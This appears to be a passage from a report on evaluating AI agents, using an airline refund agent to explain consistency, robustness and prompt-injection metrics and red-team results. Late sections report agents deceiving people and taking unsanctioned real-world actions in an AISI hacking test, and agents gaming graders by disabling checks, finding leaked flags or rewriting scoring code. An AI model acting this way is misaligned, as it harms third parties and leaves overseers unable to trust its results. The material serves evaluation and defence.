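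The measures can change by different amounts from one model to the next. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3%, an outcome consistency of 0.795 and a discrimination of 0.567 for that OpenAI model. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released four months later, reached 79.5%, 0.829 and 0.720.

The small rise in outcome consistency understates what a user would gain. If an agent used to fail a task five times out of five and now succeeds all five times, its outcome consistency for that task doesn't change, but its pass^k rises from 0 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues designed outcome consistency to be independent of accuracy, so part of the gap between accuracy and reliability follows from their definitions.

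The study has other limits. Two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and a single τ-bench task makes up almost 4% of the set. The researchers used one scaffold (the software around the model) for each benchmark, and another might have produced different results. GPT-4o's judgements of violations can be wrong. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the temperature that maximises accuracy. An early preprint contained a mistake in calculating outcome consistency, so readers should use the final version.

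Princeton HAL's *Key Findings* recommends minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before deployment, with stricter ones for agents that act without review. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant for someone who checks its work, but is unacceptable when nobody does. The airline's agent therefore needs to be more reliable when it pays small refunds on its own than when it drafts large ones for approval.

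### Whether better models will solve the problem

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because two models with equal accuracy can fail in different ways, like the steady agent and the variable agent. A model that is always right would not need the separate measurement, since it is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but consider it irrelevant in practice. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep creating harder ones.

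Their reply is strong for difficult tasks but weaker for easy ones. Pass^k can't be lower than 1 − k(1 − mean success), so an agent with a mean success of 99.9% must have a pass^5 of at least 99.5%. Greater capability almost closed the gap between mean success and success in all five runs in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which has 467 tasks that require long chains of software requests. The gap was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points for the strongest models, compared with 26.3 points for GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model.

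Other recent benchmarks show much larger gaps. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests work in customer-management software, and *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests financial auditing. The criterion in the last column below is harder to meet with more runs, so only models on the same benchmark are comparable.

| Benchmark | Runs per task | Model | Mean success | Success in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
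| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | 3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% |
| | 3 | Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 73.5% |
| | 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 75.1% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | 8 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| | 8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% |
| | 8 | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| | 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | 20 | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

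Claude Opus 5.5's results on the audit tasks are closer to those of the steady agent than the variable one. If it had the same 69% chance of success on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on only about 5% of them, but it did so on 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a much lower mean success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of tasks it solved every time was just as large, which a buyer who ranked the models by mean success would miss.

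The best model can also depend on whether users need it to succeed every time or only once. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software-engineering tasks in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved 36. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved only nine. A stable overall score also doesn't mean that an agent is stable on any given task. Claude Fable 5.1's overall score varied the least from run to run, but its results on individual tasks varied the most, and these variations cancelled out in the average.

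An agent can be accurate without giving useful confidence ratings. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested five OpenAI models in a coding agent that had to reproduce the results of scientific papers. In this small sample, the more accurate agents were also more consistent. However, the agents succeeded in 93% of runs while reporting an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence fell when their tools returned errors, but those errors did not correlate with failure, and no agent appeared to beat random guessing at identifying its own failures.

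Better models are therefore likely to become more consistent first on tasks that are easy for them. The airline can't assume that refund emails are among those tasks, and it has no reason to expect that a better model will automatically give good confidence ratings.

### How many runs a claim needs

If the agent's true failure rate is q, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the airline needs 299 flawless runs, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995. Dividing 3 by the number of flawless runs gives roughly the highest failure rate that the test has not ruled out.

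| Claimed maximum failure rate | Runs needed without a failure | Wrong refunds per day at that rate, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 50 |
| 1% | 299 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 |

If one run fails, the airline would need about 475 runs to support the 1% claim, and if two fail, about 630. The evaluator must choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good makes a pass more likely than the stated confidence implies. If engineers correct a fault, the count starts again. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence from an earlier configuration may not apply after a change to the model, instructions or tools.

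The airline could use last year's emails, since staff have already settled those refunds and can supply most of the correct answers. The sample must match the emails the agent will receive. The classical definition of reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this definition, partly because general-purpose agents may face almost any request. The airline's agent has a much narrower job, so an estimate of its failure rate is more meaningful.

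Even so, 3,000 ordinary emails might include only three of a type that makes up 0.1% of the inbox. If that type involves large losses, the evaluator should test it separately so that thousands of easy baggage refunds don't hide the result.

### When runs are not independent

The arithmetic above holds only if each run is a separate piece of evidence. If the airline tests 60 emails five times each, it has 300 runs, but the steady agent would give the same result all five times for each email. The airline would then learn no more about other emails than it would from 60 runs, and a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above about 5%. For the variable agent, all 300 runs would count as separate evidence. Evaluators don't know in advance which kind of agent they have, so using a different email for each run is safer.

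Claude Opus 5 attempted each of Li and colleagues' 507 tasks 20 times, for 10,140 runs in total. Li and colleagues treated each task's runs as a group when they calculated the uncertainty, which gave a standard error of 1.9 percentage points for the model's mean success rate. With 10,140 independent runs, the standard error would have been below 0.5 points. The estimate of average success was therefore about as precise as one from 610 independent runs.

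Runs can also affect one another. Li and colleagues reset the databases and tool sessions before every run, because a record left over from one run could help or harm the next. The airline would also have to clear its agent's memory, or the agent might recognise an email it had already handled.

Test runs done close together may share conditions that later change. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 in a later run. The researchers couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its results normally vary more than the first three runs showed. The airline should spread its tests over several days and record the exact model version each time.

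The same caution applies when a second agent checks the first. Pan and colleagues point to recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If each agent is wrong in 1% of cases, multiplying their error rates gives a 0.01% chance that both are wrong, but this assumes their errors are independent and can greatly overstate the protection. The airline would have to test the pair on the same emails and count how often both are wrong.

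The airline could reasonably run 3,000 different emails once each to estimate the failure rate, then repeat 200 of them ten times to measure consistency. It can run each new version of the agent on the same 200 emails. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends the McNemar test for this kind of comparison, which considers only the tasks that one version solves every time and the other doesn't. If the new version gains 12 such emails and loses three, a result at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. The managers should still read the three lost emails before they approve the update, because one might involve a payment to the wrong person.

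## Measuring how the agent copes with changes, faults and attacks

The airline's 3,000 test emails would show how often the agent is right under normal conditions. After launch, some customers will write in fragments and abbreviations, the booking system will sometimes fail to respond, and fraudsters will try to trick the agent into paying them. Robustness is how well the agent maintains its performance under such disturbances.

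Evaluators should test harmless variation, faults and attacks separately. Harmless variation changes the form of a request or data but not its meaning. A fault is a technical failure, such as a timeout or a garbled reply from a tool. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make the agent do something its user doesn't want. Typos and timeouts occur more or less by chance, so an average describes their effect fairly well, but it can understate the risk from an attacker who looks for the worst case and repeats it.

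### What the frameworks ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. It requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. They must also resist outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its behaviour. The Article requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lives, but it doesn't mention rephrased requests.

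Australian Government guidance requires agencies to test agents against unexpected inputs and scenarios. It describes robustness testing mainly in terms of adversarial situations, including data leaks, and covers recovery from tool faults under a separate criterion. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the most detail on how to vary the test conditions. They suggest changing the agent's tools, its model, the presence of other agents and the timing of the test.

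| Text | Harmless variation | Faults | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Only through the general duty of consistent performance | Resilience to errors and faults, for example through backups | Resilience to manipulated inputs, poisoned training data and similar attacks |
| Singapore's framework | Unusual cases | Responses to errors | Threat modelling and tracing of untrusted data |
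| Australian Government guidance | Unexpected inputs | Fault recovery of tools | Adversarial situations |
| Six-agency guidance | Edge cases and varied conditions | Chaos testing (causing failures on purpose) | Red teaming (testers act as attackers) |

None of these texts sets a minimum score. The Australian guidance asks for metrics that are simple and easy to measure, but it doesn't name any.

### The robustness ratio

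Rabanser and colleagues use a simple metric for variation and faults. They divide the agent's accuracy under the disturbance by its accuracy under normal conditions, and cap the result at 1:

robustness = min(disturbed accuracy ÷ baseline accuracy, 1)

If the airline's agent handles 80% of ordinary emails correctly but only 68% of the same emails after someone has rewritten them, its robustness is 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85. The score is capped at 1, even if an agent does better on the rewritten emails.

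A bad agent can get a perfect score on this ratio, as it can on outcome consistency. An agent that is right 20% of the time under both conditions scores 1, so the ratio is meaningful only alongside the baseline accuracy.

The ratio can also hide a serious decline in a very good agent. If accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99%, the ratio is 0.991, which looks harmless, but the agent makes ten times as many mistakes. For an agent that acts without review, the change in the error rate is more informative than the ratio.

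The ratio compares totals, so it can also miss changes in individual cases. Suppose rewriting 100 emails makes the agent fail on ten it used to get right and succeed on ten it used to get wrong. The ratio is 1, even though the outcome changed for 20 customers. The evaluator should count these reversals and compare them with the number that occur when the agent handles the same emails twice without rewriting, because some would happen anyway.

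### Typos, new formats and timeouts

Rabanser and colleagues measured these ratios for the same 15 models they tested for consistency. To test rephrasing, they had GPT-4o write five versions of every task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. To test format changes, they altered the data and tools around the agent, for example by changing a departure time from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM and using a different convention for field names. To test faults, they made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2.

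Most models scored close to 1 for faults and format changes. Scores for rephrasing varied much more between models, although the newest ones were modestly better. Most leading models lost little accuracy when the wording changed on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, but several lost a lot on GAIA, which requires open-ended research. The researchers suggest that a misread request does less damage in customer service because only a few actions are possible, while on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a different search. If they are right, the airline's agent should be less sensitive to wording than a research assistant built on the same model.

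The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but have trouble with paraphrases. This may be partly because their fault test was mild. According to their pseudocode, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. Since 20% of calls fail initially, only about 2% of all calls (0.2 × 0.105) leave the agent with an error. In a task with ten calls, the agent would meet at least one such error about 19% of the time, compared with 89% without the automatic retries.

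The format test used only the middle of three intensities, and the researchers acknowledge that they left out larger changes, such as a new version of a tool's interface or a reorganised database.

Rephrasing a request to test the agent can change its meaning. In one published example, a customer with three checked bags becomes a customer with "a few bags with me---three total", which no longer says that the bags are checked. An agent that then charged for the wrong baggage would lose a point because of a mistake in the test. The example comes from a stronger rephrasing setting than the one used for the main results, but a person should still read the rewritten requests before anyone scores the agent on them.

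### A payment that goes through without a reply

In the researchers' pseudocode, a call that ends in a fault never reaches the tool. This leaves out the fault that should worry the airline most, where the payment system sends the money but the confirmation gets lost. An agent that assumes the payment failed will pay again. It should check whether the payment exists before retrying. The evaluator can test this in a copy of the payment system by letting the payment succeed and blocking the confirmation.

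The evaluator must also decide how to score an agent that safely stops before finishing a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people, and that a system keep some of its functions when others fail. Suppose two agents each handle 100 refunds during an outage and get 68 right. The first refers the remaining 32 to staff, while the second pays the wrong amount for all 32. If the score counts only correct refunds, both agents get the same robustness ratio. The airline should therefore record correct refunds, referrals and wrong refunds separately.

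### What an attack success rate measures

For attacks, evaluators usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. Most published figures for agents concern prompt injection. The rate depends on the model and on how skilled the attackers are, what they know about the system and how often they can try.

An attacker needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of that model by the security company Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with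 ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect of repeated attempts instead of calculating it from the success rate of a single attempt.

An early government test also found that attacks succeed more often when they are repeated. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports that attacks succeeded in 57% of attempts on average across five harmful tasks. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

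The five tasks ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI found that success rates varied greatly and recommends reporting the rate for each task, since a rare theft of data may matter more than a frequent nuisance. The airline should likewise have separate rates for fraudulent refunds, leaks of passenger data and false promises.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

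The largest public test of agents described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drew 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded. Gray Swan ran a later competition with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several AI companies. It concentrated on instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios.

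Every one of the 13 models was successfully attacked at least once, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. The number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with little sign that the attackers were running out of effective attacks.

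More capable models were not necessarily safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help users choose between models. The airline's supplier therefore couldn't use a model's general ranking to infer how well it would resist attacks.

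The percentages depend heavily on the competition's rules. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing the same 8,648 successes by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also concealed it. This makes sense because a user who sees a warning can react. But Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of cases, roughly twice its official attack success rate. At the airline, a refund to a fraudster is a loss even if the agent mentions it afterwards, so the evaluator should count every such payment.

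Other rules made the attackers' work easier than usual. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't adapt to the agent's response within a conversation. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often agents fail in real use. They also warn that a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results.

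Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the attacker's effort affects the figure. The model is the same in every row:

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| Rerun of 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's test with strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| The same test, ten attempts | 33.6% |
| The same test, 100 attempts | 63% |

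### The newest published rates

The figures Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 include a test using 1,130 attacks from a newer Gray Swan competition with 28 scenarios. The chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark (the most robust model from another company), 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for the GPT-5.6 Luna variant. With one attempt, it was 0.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

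Anthropic has a stake in this comparison, but Gray Swan built the test with government institutes and other developers. Anthropic also ran its own models without extra safeguards, while its competitors' models may have had some.

In other tests, the attackers refined their methods by interacting with models. The table gives the results for models that reasoned at length before acting and had no extra safeguards. The last three columns show in how many scenarios at least one attack succeeded.

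| Model | Gray Swan attacks, 15 attempts | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | Web browsing, 10 attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |

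No model is the most robust in every column. Claude Sonnet 5 has the worst result in the first test and the best in coding and web browsing. Claude Mythos 5 does well in the first test but fails in more than half of the browsing scenarios. The first column alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a browsing agent.

In coding, only 0.56% of all attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in a third of the scenarios. The share of scenarios matters more when an attacker can try 200 times.

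A model's settings also affect its results. When Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned at length, the share of successful attempts fell from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in web browsing. The airline therefore has to test its agent with the settings it will use after launch.

Extra safeguards made a large difference in the browsing test. Anthropic added a filter that looks for injected instructions and a second program that blocks dangerous actions. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. This rules out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 2.3% of scenarios, but only for similar scenarios and attackers. Anthropic described even a 1% attack success rate as "meaningful risk" when it released an earlier browser agent.

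Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's published results, GPT-5.6 resisted attacks well in direct conversation but was more vulnerable when they arrived through tools and outside content. The result for tools and outside content is the relevant one for the airline's agent, because it reads customers' emails as outside content.

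Figures from different developers are rarely comparable. For example, Meta reports that two safeguards together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark. VentureBeat points out that this result measures the safeguards, not a model in a particular product. An attack success rate is useful to a buyer only if the developer also states the type of agent, the safeguards, the number of attempts and what the attacker knew.

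### Whether known attacks predict new ones

An evaluator can show that an agent is vulnerable by finding one known attack that works, but learns much less if a thousand known attacks fail, because a real attacker can invent a new one.

In CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model's resistance to old attacks was a very poor guide to its resistance to new ones. The strongest attack included with the public benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this particular model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for.

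Known attacks also become less useful for testing as developers improve their models against them. Anthropic has stopped reporting results on the benchmark from the competition that Zou and colleagues describe, because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. The company warns that fixed sets of attacks can create a false sense of security. Even its coding test is not fully adaptive, because the attacker practised on earlier models before being tested against Claude Opus 5. An attacker that practised on Claude Opus 5 itself might do better.

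Old attacks can still be useful for testing, depending on which models they first worked on. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks collected only from weak models are therefore an easy test. The reruns also ranked the models in broadly the same order as the competition, although Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer stood out as the weakest. Fixed attacks are thus better for comparing models than for estimating how often a determined attacker would succeed.

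However, the comparison is unfair to a model if testers collected the attacks by trying them on that model. Anthropic notes this problem for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks.

The airline could run a fixed set of attacks on every new version of its agent, since this takes little effort and shows whether an update has reopened an old weakness. Before launch, it should also give skilled testers several days to find new attacks on the complete agent, with its real instructions, tools and safeguards. The testers should record every attempt, including failures, and use the payment system's records to judge whether an attack succeeded. Throughout the test, they should also send honest emails to check that the agent still helps real customers, because an agent that treated every customer as a fraudster would have an attack success rate of zero.

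Whenever an attack works, the testers should repeat it to see how often it works again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time on the same model. One repeatable attack can therefore cost the airline a lot of money even if the average success rate is low. If fraudsters send 50 malicious emails a day and 0.2% succeed, the agent pays one fraudulent refund about every ten days. But if they find an email that works half the time and send it 50 times in a day, the agent will pay about 25 refunds, or $5,000.

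## Building tests whose results can be trusted

The airline's tests of the agent's controls, reliability and resistance to attack all need test emails, a copy of the booking and payment systems, fixed settings for the agent and a way to grade what it did. A fault in any of these four things can make a bad agent pass or a good one fail.

### The institutes' joint exercise

Government AI institutes ran into many such faults when they tested agents together. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise of a network whose participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission. The models are anonymous because the exercise was meant to teach participants about testing methods, not to rank models.

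Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models, A and B, acted as agents with simulated tools and attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, a file contained injected instructions, or an ordinary request carried a hidden risk, such as a password in a batch of tweets. The UK led the cybersecurity tests, in which models E and F looked for secret strings, called flags, in 40 hard challenges from the benchmark Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode.

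Model A passed between 33% and 57% of the fraud and leakage tasks, depending on the language, and Model B passed between 14% and 35%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of Model A. Each model attempted each task once per language, and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, so small gaps between languages mean little.

The pass rates also mix safety with competence. In tasks with a hidden risk, an agent failed if it couldn't operate its tools, even if it did no harm. In tasks with injected instructions, an agent passed if the attack had no effect, and some agents passed after copying the malicious text without treating it as an instruction. Neither result shows how a more competent agent would behave. The airline should therefore count harmful actions, refusals and technical failures separately.

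### Faulty tasks

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because the other 24 contained errors. That many faulty tasks can make a worse agent score higher than a better one. An agent that solves 80% of the sound tasks and fails all the faulty ones would score 42% on the full set, while one that solves 70% of the sound tasks but happens to match the wrong expected answer in half of the faulty ones would score 60%.

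Small mistakes can spoil a task. The instructions for one Intercode challenge named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In the joint exercise, translation added errors. A translator might change a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looked the person up, so an agent's apparent weakness in one language could be a fault in the test.

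Other tasks had no agreed answer. For example, the institutes' reviewers disagreed over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the runs begin. At the airline, two experienced employees could independently work out the correct refund for each test email. If they disagree, the managers should clarify the fare rule or drop the email. Someone should also complete a sample of the tasks using only the agent's tools, to confirm that they can be solved.

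### Realistic surroundings

IMDA recommends a test environment that mirrors real use as closely as possible, but also advises organisations to weigh realism against the danger of giving an untested agent tools that affect the real world.

Unrealistic tools and faulty environments produce misleading failures. In the joint exercise, a simulated GitHub search tool did not support the site's usual search commands, and agents that used them got nothing back. In the cybersecurity tests, a keyword search found signs of environment faults, such as missing files and timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. Most of these tasks had other solutions, so the faults didn't cause every failure, but they probably lowered the scores.

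Google and the Singapore government tested computer-use agents in more realistic surroundings. Their trial covered applications for social assistance, quality checks of government websites, and safety tests of other companies' chatbots. For the chatbot tests, the agent had to enter prompts that real users had written to get around safety rules, and record the replies. It handled different languages and formats well. But it worked from screenshots and had trouble copying long replies accurately, a problem that a test with short replies would have missed.

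The agent worked with real chatbots, some in staging environments for safety, so the testers could see whether it refreshed a session, waited for slow pages or tried again after reaching a usage limit. They also built a malicious chatbot that put instructions in its replies, and the agent sometimes obeyed and opened arbitrary web addresses. IMDA suggests a list of permitted websites as one remedy and recommends that people supervise such agents during the tests.

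### When a test reaches the real world

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

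AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do at their best. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also suggested that no permitted solution existed, but agents misbehaved in runs with correct instructions too. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself.

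AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its work around 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and redesigning its tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In a later analysis of the incident, AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

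The Australian Signals Directorate takes the same position in *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026. It warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. Testers should first work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. They should also give the agent limited permissions and short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly, and test the emergency shutdown.

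The guidance is for cybersecurity tests, but most of it also applies to the airline. The copy of the payment system should have no connection to a bank, and every email the agent sends should go to an internal mailbox. Otherwise, the engineers can make the copy as realistic as possible, with real error messages, normal delays and the same refund limits.

### Giving the agent a fair chance

An agent may fail because it lacked time, tools or suitable settings. In the cybersecurity tests, Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E had been repeating itself. At some point in 55% of its runs on Intercode and Cybench, its written reasoning barely changed from one step to the next. A stronger model might have used the extra tokens well, so AISI's project summary, *International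 joint testing exercise*, recommends trying several limits before the full test and choosing one beyond which more tokens no longer help.

Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as temperature, the randomness setting, rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. (AISI's summary swaps the two models.) Changing the instructions made no significant difference for either model.

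The institutes also removed the agents' Python tool but left Python installed on the computer, so the agents ran it from the command line instead. They succeeded almost as often, but on Intercode, Model E used 13 times as many tokens and Model F used 120 times as many. This matters for testing permissions, because removing a tool from an agent's list doesn't prevent an action that another tool can perform.

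The purpose of a test determines how hard evaluators should try to get the best performance from an agent. To measure refund accuracy, the airline should use the same settings it will use after launch. To find out how much damage the agent could do, testers should give it generous limits and several attempts. Repeated runs also matter because results can vary. On 57% of the Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others.

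### Who grades the results

Scripts are the best graders for anything the airline can define exactly, such as whether the right card received the right amount. They cost little to run and give the same result every time, but they check only what their programmers thought of. People can judge a promise or an explanation, though slowly and not always consistently. In the joint exercise, two reviewers of the same trajectory sometimes disagreed about whether it was harmful. Some reviewers forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others often chose "not applicable".

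Language models can read thousands of trajectories, so evaluators increasingly use them as judges. The institutes compared two such judges with human reviewers. Model C disagreed with the humans on about 23% of tasks on average, ranging from 15% to 36% depending on the language. Model D disagreed on about 28%, ranging from 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The human reviewers also made mistakes, so these rates don't measure the judges' errors alone.

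In most languages the judges were more lenient than the human graders. One task was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In other cases an agent began a malicious task, then paused to ask a question. The human graders failed it for starting, but some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. One judge recorded an "outright refusal" even though it had noted that the agent had begun the task.

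When violations are rare, a judge can also miss many of them and still have a low rate of disagreement with the correct verdicts. Suppose the airline's agent breaks a rule in 50 of 1,000 conversations, and a judge misses 15 of these and wrongly flags 19 of the other 950. The judge is wrong in only 3.4% of conversations, and its total of 54 violations is close to the true 50, but it has missed 30% of the real violations. The airline should test the judge with planted violations, as it tests its staff with planted errors.

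Better instructions can improve a judge. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a model-based tool that CAISI built to search its own test records. The tool became more reliable when it received the intended solution to each task and examples of what it should and shouldn't flag. CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, had people check the results, and then narrowed the criteria. It also combined the verdicts of several models and used their disagreements to find unclear rules.

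The airline could use scripts to check every payment and a model judge to check the agent's replies for false promises. Staff would then review every reply the judge flagged and a random sample of those it passed.

### Agents that find a shortcut

An agent can earn a good grade without doing the task. CAISI divides such cases into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds an answer that it wouldn't have in real use. In grader gaming, it satisfies the grader without achieving what the task was meant to test. CAISI found both in its records and confirmed the successful cases by hand:

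| Benchmark | Shortcut | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding the flag in a solution posted online | Three by GPT-5, one by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Reading a later version of the code in which someone had fixed the fault | Two by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the tests without a real repair, for example by disabling a check | Five by o4-mini |
| CVE-Bench (software attacks) | Causing the required damage without using the assigned vulnerability | Several models, on several tasks |

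In one CVE-Bench case, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific flaw to make a server hang. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success.

Five false repairs in 498 tasks add only one percentage point to a score. But CAISI's CVE-Bench results cover only 15 tasks, so passing one task through a loophole can add nearly seven points. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model CAISI checked tried to guess the flag in at least one Cybench task, and none guessed correctly. NIST also cites earlier cases, including models that rewrote the scoring code in tests by the evaluation group METR.

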